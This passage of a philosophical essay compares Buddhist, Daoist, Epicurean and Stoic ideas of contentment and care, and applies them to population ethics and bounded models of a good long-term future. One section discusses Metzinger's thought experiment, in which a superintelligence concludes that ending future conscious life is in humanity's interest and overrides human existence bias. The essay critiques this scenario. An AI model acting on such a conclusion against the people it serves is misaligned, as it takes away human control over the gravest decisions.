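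Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism who took these verses as an argument about what really exists, objected that pain makes no sense without somebody to feel it. The argument also seems to depend on the older Buddhist theory that wholes are unreal but their smallest parts are real, which would make pains more real than people. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, whose members held that nothing has an independent nature. On that view pains are no more real than people, so it is harder to see why he should deny that the pain has an owner but still accept the pain.

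Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, find some of the other steps weak too. A hand looks after a foot because both belong to one functioning body, whereas people seem to have separate interests. Hierocles used nearly the same comparison for brothers and had an answer to this objection. He argued that a hand with a mind of its own would still look after the eyes, since it could not do its work without them. But that is a reason to help those one depends on, and few people depend on a stranger a thousand miles away.

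The poem's history makes it harder to find one consistent argument in it. Priest and colleagues describe an older, shorter version that includes the comparison of the hand and foot but lacks almost all of verses 100–113, which contain nearly all of the argument about ownerless suffering. In the older version the bodhisattva identifies with other people's bodies and treats the world as one body, whereas in the longer one he gives up the idea of a self altogether. Some scholars think Śāntideva revised his own work, while others suspect an editor with different views.

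Early Buddhists also denied that there is a lasting self, but they did not conclude that everyone must take the bodhisattva's vow. Śāntideva quotes a scripture that compares the false view of a self to the root of a tree and harmful emotions to its branches, which all wither when the root is cut. He has to assume that compassion, unlike these emotions, does not depend on the false view of a self, and the Tibetan monastics' answers about the medicine do not support that assumption.

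### Does the bodhisattva want to maximize anything?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of ethics this is. Harris (2015) reports in *On the Classification of Śāntideva's Ethics in the Bodhicaryāvatāra* that Damien Keown and James Whitehill have stressed how much Buddhist ethics has in common with virtue ethics, while Charles Goodman has argued that it is consequentialist. Consequentialists judge actions by how good their results are for everyone. On Goodman's reading, Śāntideva thinks people should do whatever best promotes the welfare of all sentient beings.

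Some verses fit this reading very well, because Śāntideva seems to be comparing totals in them. In verse 105 of the eighth chapter, he says that a compassionate person should bring about one person's suffering if it would end the suffering of many. In the fifth chapter, he tells bodhisattvas not to give up their lives for someone less compassionate than themselves, but to do so for an equal, since then nothing is lost overall.

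Jay Garfield reads the poem differently. He thinks Śāntideva is mainly describing how a person can come to see the world without putting himself at the centre, and that consequentialism and other modern theories leave this out. In their chapter, Priest and colleagues set out three ways to read the verses on self and others: as a meditation that makes people less selfish, an argument from the unreality of persons, or an argument that favouring oneself is arbitrary. They note that the passage opens with an instruction to meditate and appears among other subjects for meditation, such as the repulsiveness of the body. They also acknowledge that Goodman would disagree with much of what they say.

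A meditation can contain an argument, so this evidence does not rule out Goodman's reading. In a later essay, Harris gives up his attempt to treat the verses only as a way to reduce selfishness, and accepts that Śāntideva may also have meant to convince people by reasoning.

The disagreement affects how much a bodhisattva would want. On Goodman's reading, another world full of suffering beings gives her as much reason to act as the last one did, and she would welcome anything that helped her reach it. On Garfield's, an attitude that leaves nobody out matters most, and she could have it completely while helping one sick monk. Śāntideva supports Garfield on this point in the fifth chapter. He asks how the Buddhas of the past could have perfected generosity if that meant ending poverty, since the world is still poor. He concludes that perfect generosity is a state of mind, the willingness to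 give everything to everyone.

But a person who really had this willingness would presumably help with whatever she had. Śāntideva also prays to become food and drink in times of famine, and it would be odd to pray for this and then not share the grain one has. The two readings differ most for a bodhisattva alone in a hut, and differ less as she gains the power to help.

Some researchers have applied the idea of boundless care to artificial intelligence. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor et al., 2022) proposes that a being's intelligence grows as it becomes able to care about more, and uses the bodhisattva's vow as a model for extending care without limit. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen et al., 2025) recommends building boundless care into AI systems, along with mindfulness and a recognition that things and selves lack fixed boundaries.

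### What equanimity restrains

Equanimity is the last of the four immeasurable attitudes and is compatible with the other three, though it might seem to rule them out. A person with equanimity still wants others to be well, but she does not favour her friends, resent her enemies or lose her composure when she fails. Buddhaghosa warns that ordinary indifference is easy to mistake for equanimity. A monk develops equanimity by reflecting that beings are the owners of their own deeds. For example, he can wish that his brother would stop drinking, but he can't do it for him.

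Śāntideva makes a similar point about frustration, asking why we should be upset about something if it can be put right, and what use being upset is if it can't. In chapter 8 he considers the objection that compassion causes much suffering, and answers that this suffering is small compared with the suffering in the world. He says that bodhisattvas who have trained their minds will plunge into hell to help others as geese plunge into a pool of lotuses, and that their joy when other beings are freed is enough for them.

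Equanimity therefore limits distress and favouritism, but not how many beings a person wants to help. Someone with equanimity could want something that nobody will ever fully achieve, and still not feel the restlessness that Buddhists associate with craving. It is less clear that she would work as hard as someone who was more distressed. Parents of a sick child often do extraordinary things because they cannot bear the thought that the child might not recover, though they also pay for useless treatments for the same reason.

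### The sage, the seabird and the small fish

The *Daodejing* also connects wanting little with giving a lot. In chapter 67 the speaker says that he has three treasures: compassion, frugality, and not daring to put himself ahead of the world. He claims that frugality allows him to be generous. In chapter 81 the sages do not hoard, and the more they do for other people, the more they have. In chapter 49 they treat the people's hearts as their own, and are good to those who are good and to those who are not.

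These chapters of the Daodejing set no limit on how many people a sage cares about. But they contain nothing like a vow to reach everyone, and the ideal villagers of chapter 80 never visit the next state. In chapter 5, the sage treats the people as straw dogs, ceremonial figures that were thrown away after use. Readers often take this to mean that he has no favourites, but the comparison is still cold.

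Unlike the other schools, the Daoists distrust large plans, even those meant to help people. The Daodejing says in chapter 29 that anyone who tries to take hold of the world and improve it will ruin it. Chapter 60 compares governing a large state to cooking a small fish, which falls apart if the cook keeps turning it. Chapter 57 says that the people become poorer as prohibitions multiply.

In the *Zhuangzi*, a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The marquis is delighted and gives it wine, ceremonial music and the meat of an ox, pig and sheep. The bird is too dazed and miserable to eat or drink, and dies after three days. In another story, two emperors want to repay the kindness of a third, Hundun, who has no eyes, ears, nose or mouth. They bore these seven openings in him, one each day, and he dies on the seventh day.

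These benefactors all wanted to help, but failed because they assumed others needed what they themselves enjoyed. The stories don't show that they should have cared less. A marquis who knew about seabirds could have left this one by the water with some fish, and done the same for a thousand. But such mistakes are easier to make on a large scale, because a ruler cannot watch a million people as closely as the marquis could have watched one bird.

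Famine is a harder case for the Daoist approach, because the advice to leave people alone works best when interference caused the trouble. Chapter 75 of the Daodejing attributes starvation to rulers who take too much grain in taxes. If so, a ruler can end the famine by taking less, without any grand project. But sometimes the rain fails, and then somebody has to have stored grain, built roads and organized carts.

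The Daoists are also suspicious of motives. A man may want to feed the province partly to be remembered for it, and then another benefactor's success will disappoint him. In chapter 2 of the Daodejing, the sages complete their work without claiming credit for it. Someone who follows their example can still want people to eat without competing to be the one who feeds them.

### Where each tradition puts the limit

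| | Whom the contented person wants to help | What each of them needs | What restrains the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurus on friendship | Mainly friends | Safety, plain food and company | Keeping out of politics |
| Diogenes of Oenoanda | Anyone who can use philosophy, now or later | The same | Teaching, not governing |
| Stoics | All human beings, including future ones | Enough for the body, and wisdom | Justice, and calm when efforts fail |
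| Śāntideva | All sentient beings | Freedom from suffering | Equanimity |
| *Daodejing* | The people, with no stated limit | Food, comfort and to be left alone | Distrust of large plans |

Only the Epicureans who cared mainly about their friends clearly limited their concern for others. Diogenes and the Stoics set no limit on the number of people to care about, though the Stoics excluded animals. Śāntideva excluded nobody. He is the clearest example of someone who thought that understanding the self correctly should make a person want less for herself and far more for everyone else.

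The limits in the last column differ in kind. Someone can want every being to be well and still refuse to build a canal because she doubts that she knows what the people downstream need. Her doubt reduces what she asks for now. If she later learned how to help them without doing harm, a Daoist could have no objection to the canal, and a bodhisattva would want to know where else people needed help.

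## How much would contented people ask of a very large future?

Suppose each person needs at most c, enough for food, shelter, safety and some time with friends. Then N people need at most cN. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia", a solar system of a hundred billion free and happy people. If they were all contented, they would need only one star.

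Contented people's total demand is limited only if their population is. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of stars that humanity could ever affect at about 10^22. If a population that needed one star doubled every century, it would need all of those stars after 73 doublings, or 7,300 years, even if each person wanted no more than an Epicurean does. People couldn't travel fast enough to reach them all by then. Even a population that never grew would need a new star when its old one burned out.

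### Did the traditions want more people?

The Stoics came closest to recommending population growth. Cato says a wise man will want to marry and have children, because nature intends it. This gives a couple a reason to start a family, but not to have eight children rather than two, and Cato doesn't say that a larger human race would be better.

The ideal state in chapter 80 of the *Daodejing* has few people, but the writer doesn't say how many such states there should be. Early Buddhists admired monks and nuns who had no children. They also believed that a baby was a being who had already lived elsewhere, so having one did not add to the number of beings. The bodhisattva's vow is to free the beings that already exist, so it is not a reason to create more.

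Epicurus's view on whether a wise man will marry and have children is uncertain, because the sentence about it in Diogenes Laertius is corrupt and editors have read it in opposite ways. His theory also makes it hard to see why a contented person would do anything so demanding. Gillham, in *Expressing Tranquility*, compares this to the old puzzle of why a God who lacks nothing would create a world. He answers that some activities are worthwhile because they express tranquillity, not because they add to it. A contented couple might have a child for that reason, much as cheerful people sing, but that reason wouldn't make them want as many children as possible.

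This leaves open how much a contented life adds to the value of the world. A modern hedonist could accept Epicurus's limit on pleasure, score each contented life at 1, and add up the scores. Total value would then grow in proportion to the population, even though no life could score more than 1. Another modern reader could say that a contented life is merely free of problems and so adds nothing. The table compares the two methods, counting each suffering life as −1.

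| World | Contented lives count | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A thousand contented people | 1,000 | 0 |
| A million contented people | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A million contented people and ten who suffer | 999,990 | −10 |

No surviving text shows Epicurus adding up different people's pleasures in either way.

### Tranquilism

Some recent writers have developed the second method. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, draws on Buddhism and Epicurus for a theory of what makes experiences good or bad. He says a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change, meaning a conscious need for something in her present experience to be different. His scale therefore runs from perfect moments down through worse and worse ones, with no positive half. On this view, intense pleasure is valuable only because it removes cravings.

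Gloor asks you to imagine lying half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. You could have the most intense pleasure you have ever felt, but you would have to walk through the cold for a minute to reach it. The pleasure would last two hours, and you would remember none of it the next day. Hedonism implies that you should get up. Gloor thinks it is perfectly acceptable to stay in bed, since nothing there is bothering you.

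One objection is that most people enjoy pizza more than potatoes. Gloor replies that someone absorbed in eating potatoes, wanting nothing else, finds nothing wrong with the moment, and that only an outsider comparing the two meals would call hers worse. But someone who isn't comparing the meals can't tell us that they are equally good. She might eat potatoes one evening and pizza the next, crave neither, and still judge the second evening better. Epicurus's account has the same gap, because needing no more pleasure doesn't show that someone has the most there is.

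Gloor has a better answer about the greatest moments of a life, such as holding one's newborn child. He says they matter largely because of what people have hoped and worked for, and would lose much of their appeal if they rested on false memories. He allows that achieving such goals may have value of its own, since tranquilism covers only experiences and is not a complete moral theory. But this also weakens the limit on how much contented people would ask of the future, because a person with no cravings could still have the goal of exploring every galaxy, and tranquilism would not count against it.

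*Notes on equanimity from the inside*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a meditative state that didn't fit neatly on a scale from bad to good. This lends some support to Gloor's suspicion of that scale, but it doesn't show that no other state could be better.

Gloor extends the theory to states without experience. If a lack of pleasure is a problem only for someone who feels the lack, then dreamless sleep and never having been born are both as good as bliss. On this view, creating new happy beings is never valuable in itself.

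### The less suffering, the better

Tranquilism belongs to a family of views that Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, sums up as "the less this, the better". Depending on the view, "this" could be craving, pain, disturbance, frustrated preferences, unmet needs or something else. Ajantaival says that populations without problems are equally perfect whatever their size, so there is no reason to prefer a larger one.

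He notes that for Epicureans bliss is the complete absence of pain, so maximizing bliss and minimizing pain are the same goal. This is true for one person but not when the number of people can change, because another painless life adds bliss without removing any pain.

A main attraction of these views is that they avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If the value of good lives adds up, a world that contains many people in torment can be better than one where everyone flourishes, as long as it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Ajantaival denies that any number of those lives could make up for the torment.

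His critics object that no life would then be worth living for its own sake. A perfect year would be as good as a perfect century, and better than a century with one unsatisfied preference. Ajantaival replies that this holds only for lives cut off from all others. Real people help one another, so someone could do far more good in a century than in a year. The reply is convincing in a world full of suffering. But if everybody's problems had been solved, nobody would have suffering left to relieve, and no life would have this kind of value either. Ajantaival could accept this and say nobody would be worse off for it.

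On these views, nothing can be better than a world without suffering, so there is an upper limit on value. Below that limit, the views can be as demanding as any linear view. Suppose there is an equal amount of suffering around each of a billion stars, and relieving it takes one unit of resources per star. Someone who wants to relieve it all will ask for a billion units and value the last as highly as the first. In an infinite universe with suffering everywhere, no finite amount would be enough. The same person would ask for nothing if the universe were empty or already free of suffering.

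### Would an empty world be best?

If the absence of suffering is the best possible state, a painless end to all life would achieve it. Knutsson (2017) calls this the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimize suffering. He replies that it gives no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism, which faces similar arguments. For example, someone who wants the greatest total happiness would have a reason to kill everyone if happier beings could take their place. His reply shows that the two theories share a problem, but it doesn't solve it.

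Others try to remove the problem. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces suffering with frustrated needs, so the theory no longer requires people to end all sentient life. Gloor argues that most people have the goal of going on living, and that a theory of experience doesn't entitle anyone to override it. His answer protects people who already exist, but it gives no reason to regret a world in which nobody had ever existed.

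Knutsson holds that zero is the best possible population size, and thinks that Epicureans and some other older thinkers essentially had the answers in population ethics. Epicurus would have disliked the conclusion that zero is best. In the Letter to Menoeceus he attacks the saying that it is best never to have been born, and asks why anyone who believes it doesn't depart from life. This argument is weak, since a person can regret having been born and still have reasons to go on living. But it shows that he didn't think his view of death made an empty world preferable.

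People also object that, on a strict minimalist view, a pinprick could outweigh any amount of happiness. In a discussion of *Against negative utilitarianism*, another Forum post, one participant admitted to acting as though pleasure could outweigh a pinprick, but found it more obvious that nobody should allow one person to be tortured to create a thousand blissful people. Many people probably share both intuitions. A theory that gives great weight to severe suffering and little to pinpricks would fit these intuitions better than a strict minimalist view.

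### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that knows more than all of humanity, reasons better about ethics and fully respects human interests. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realize, and that people care more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and that people can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to stay alive.

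Metzinger says that this scenario is a way of thinking more clearly about the risks of AI and about human values, not a prediction. He connects existence bias with *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence or becoming. In a second scenario he considers, the superintelligence helps people change their brains and escape suffering altogether. He adds that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a vegan Buddha.

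The argument depends on two doubtful steps. The first is the claim that most conscious life has a negative balance, which Metzinger admits might be false. The second is the inference that non-existence is in somebody's interest because nobody suffers from it. Epicurus used the same fact to argue that death is nothing to us, which would make it neither a harm nor a benefit. The Buddhist term doesn't support the conclusion much either, because the Buddha's list of cravings includes the craving for annihilation, so a monk who longed for everything to stop would still have a craving to overcome.

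Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, has some sympathy with the idea of existence bias but thinks the thought experiment leaves too much unspecified. There are many ways to teach a machine ethics, and its conclusions will depend on the method its makers choose. If the machine can't persuade people by argument that it has understood their values, they may reasonably doubt that it has. He would prefer a compromise that nearly everyone could support, with comparatively little suffering and with safeguards against disaster. That probably rules out ending the human race but could include Metzinger's second scenario.

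### One part in 10^22

A person who wants a flourishing future may also be hard to satisfy, even if there is a ceiling on how good she thinks it can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has more than half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They then consider a view that makes four assumptions:

1. There is a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, and not just on the value of the whole universe.
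2. The ceiling is low enough that a common-sense utopia in one solar system is at least halfway to it.
3. Goods and bads each have their own limit, and people apply the two limits separately before combining the results.
4. Goods and bads have equal weight, so that one solar system full of bads is at least halfway to the worst possible score.

Imagine a civilization around all 10^22 stars in which one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bads. The goods are so plentiful that they score almost 1, but the bads fill a single star system, so they score −0.5 or worse. The total is at most about 0.5, so the future is not mostly great. For comparison, Forethought's *Better Futures* puts global wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10^22 of that is four millionths of a cent.

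Such a person might ask for very little of the universe, although the result sounds as if she would demand all of it, and perfection too. Take the bounded formula 1 − e^(−r/k), measure r in star systems, and set k so that one good system scores 0.5. Suppose one part in a thousand of everything people build turns out badly.

| Star systems settled | Goods and bads limited separately | Bads subtracted from goods first |
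|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | almost 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| 10^22 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

In the middle column, the best number of systems is about ten. Beyond that, adding more hardly improves the goods, while the bads keep accumulating. Someone with this view would stop at ten and work on preventing harm, unless she could keep the share of bads in settlements far below one part in a thousand.

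The last column describes a person who is easy to satisfy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find her view strange for another reason. On her view, a future where millions of galaxies of good lives exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system makes it mostly great. If she also puts no limit on how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future may lead her to prefer extinction. The separate view has a different problem if it limits how bad things can get, because vast amounts of extra suffering hardly count once a world is near that limit. Removing the limit avoids this, but then even less suffering is enough to spoil the future.

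The four assumptions fit the traditions badly. Epicurus told people to weigh the pleasures and pains of their choices on a single scale. He did not apply that scale to humanity as a whole, so one unhappy stranger at a distant star would not have troubled him. The Stoics left the running of the universe to providence. Neither school had a reason to calculate how far a civilization fell short of the best one possible. The Daoist writers distrusted even plans far less ambitious than shaping a civilization's future.

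Śāntideva comes nearer, but he would have rejected the limit on bads. He argued that no one's pain counts for less than anyone else's, whereas in the formula above a second star system of suffering matters only half as much as the first. Even without the model, he would have objected to the one bad system in 10^22 and gone to help those suffering there.

The result therefore applies mainly to people who use the traditions' idea of enough to score the whole future. Even for them, a low score need not mean a bad world. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be wildly better than the world today.

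### Keeping what is enough

Contented people may want more than c in order to protect it. If they can defend themselves only by holding a tenth as much as their strongest neighbour, they will want one galaxy when the neighbour has ten, and a billion when it has ten billion. Their demand is then linear in the neighbour's wealth, although they have no use for the extra galaxies except defence.

People who care about others can also be extorted in a way that wouldn't work on anyone else. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Even if Bob wants only bread and water for himself, he could lose everything else he controls. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented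 such threats, or that it would last.

If people can rely on agreements, contentment makes bargaining much easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society in which most people would be happy with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. If the first group kept the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies, the second would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, and each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that giving people with easily satisfied views nearly everything they want could take very few resources, and that people should aim to do so.

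Suppose instead that the two groups each begin with half the galaxies. The contented group can offer nearly all of its half, almost doubling the other group's share. It doesn't need luxuries, so in return it could ask for a guarantee of safety and a ban on cruelty in every galaxy. A group with linear values should accept as long as these conditions reduce the value of its larger share by less than half. But a bodhisattva might refuse to give up a galaxy if she thought she could help its inhabitants more by keeping it.

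Over time, though, contented people may own a smaller and smaller share of the wealth. Forethought discusses how groups that save more or have more children can come to hold most of it without persuading or coercing anybody. Suppose two groups start with equal fortunes. One spends or gives away everything its fortune earns, and the other reinvests everything at 2 per cent a year. After a thousand years, the second group is about 400 million times richer.

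Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this partly as a hopeful possibility, since altruists have a reason to save for future people. But patient people who want galaxies for themselves also have a reason to save. The process could also come too late to matter if people divide up the stars soon. If it has time to work, people who always want more could account for most of the demand for resources in the far future, even if nearly everyone who reflected carefully had been content with a little.
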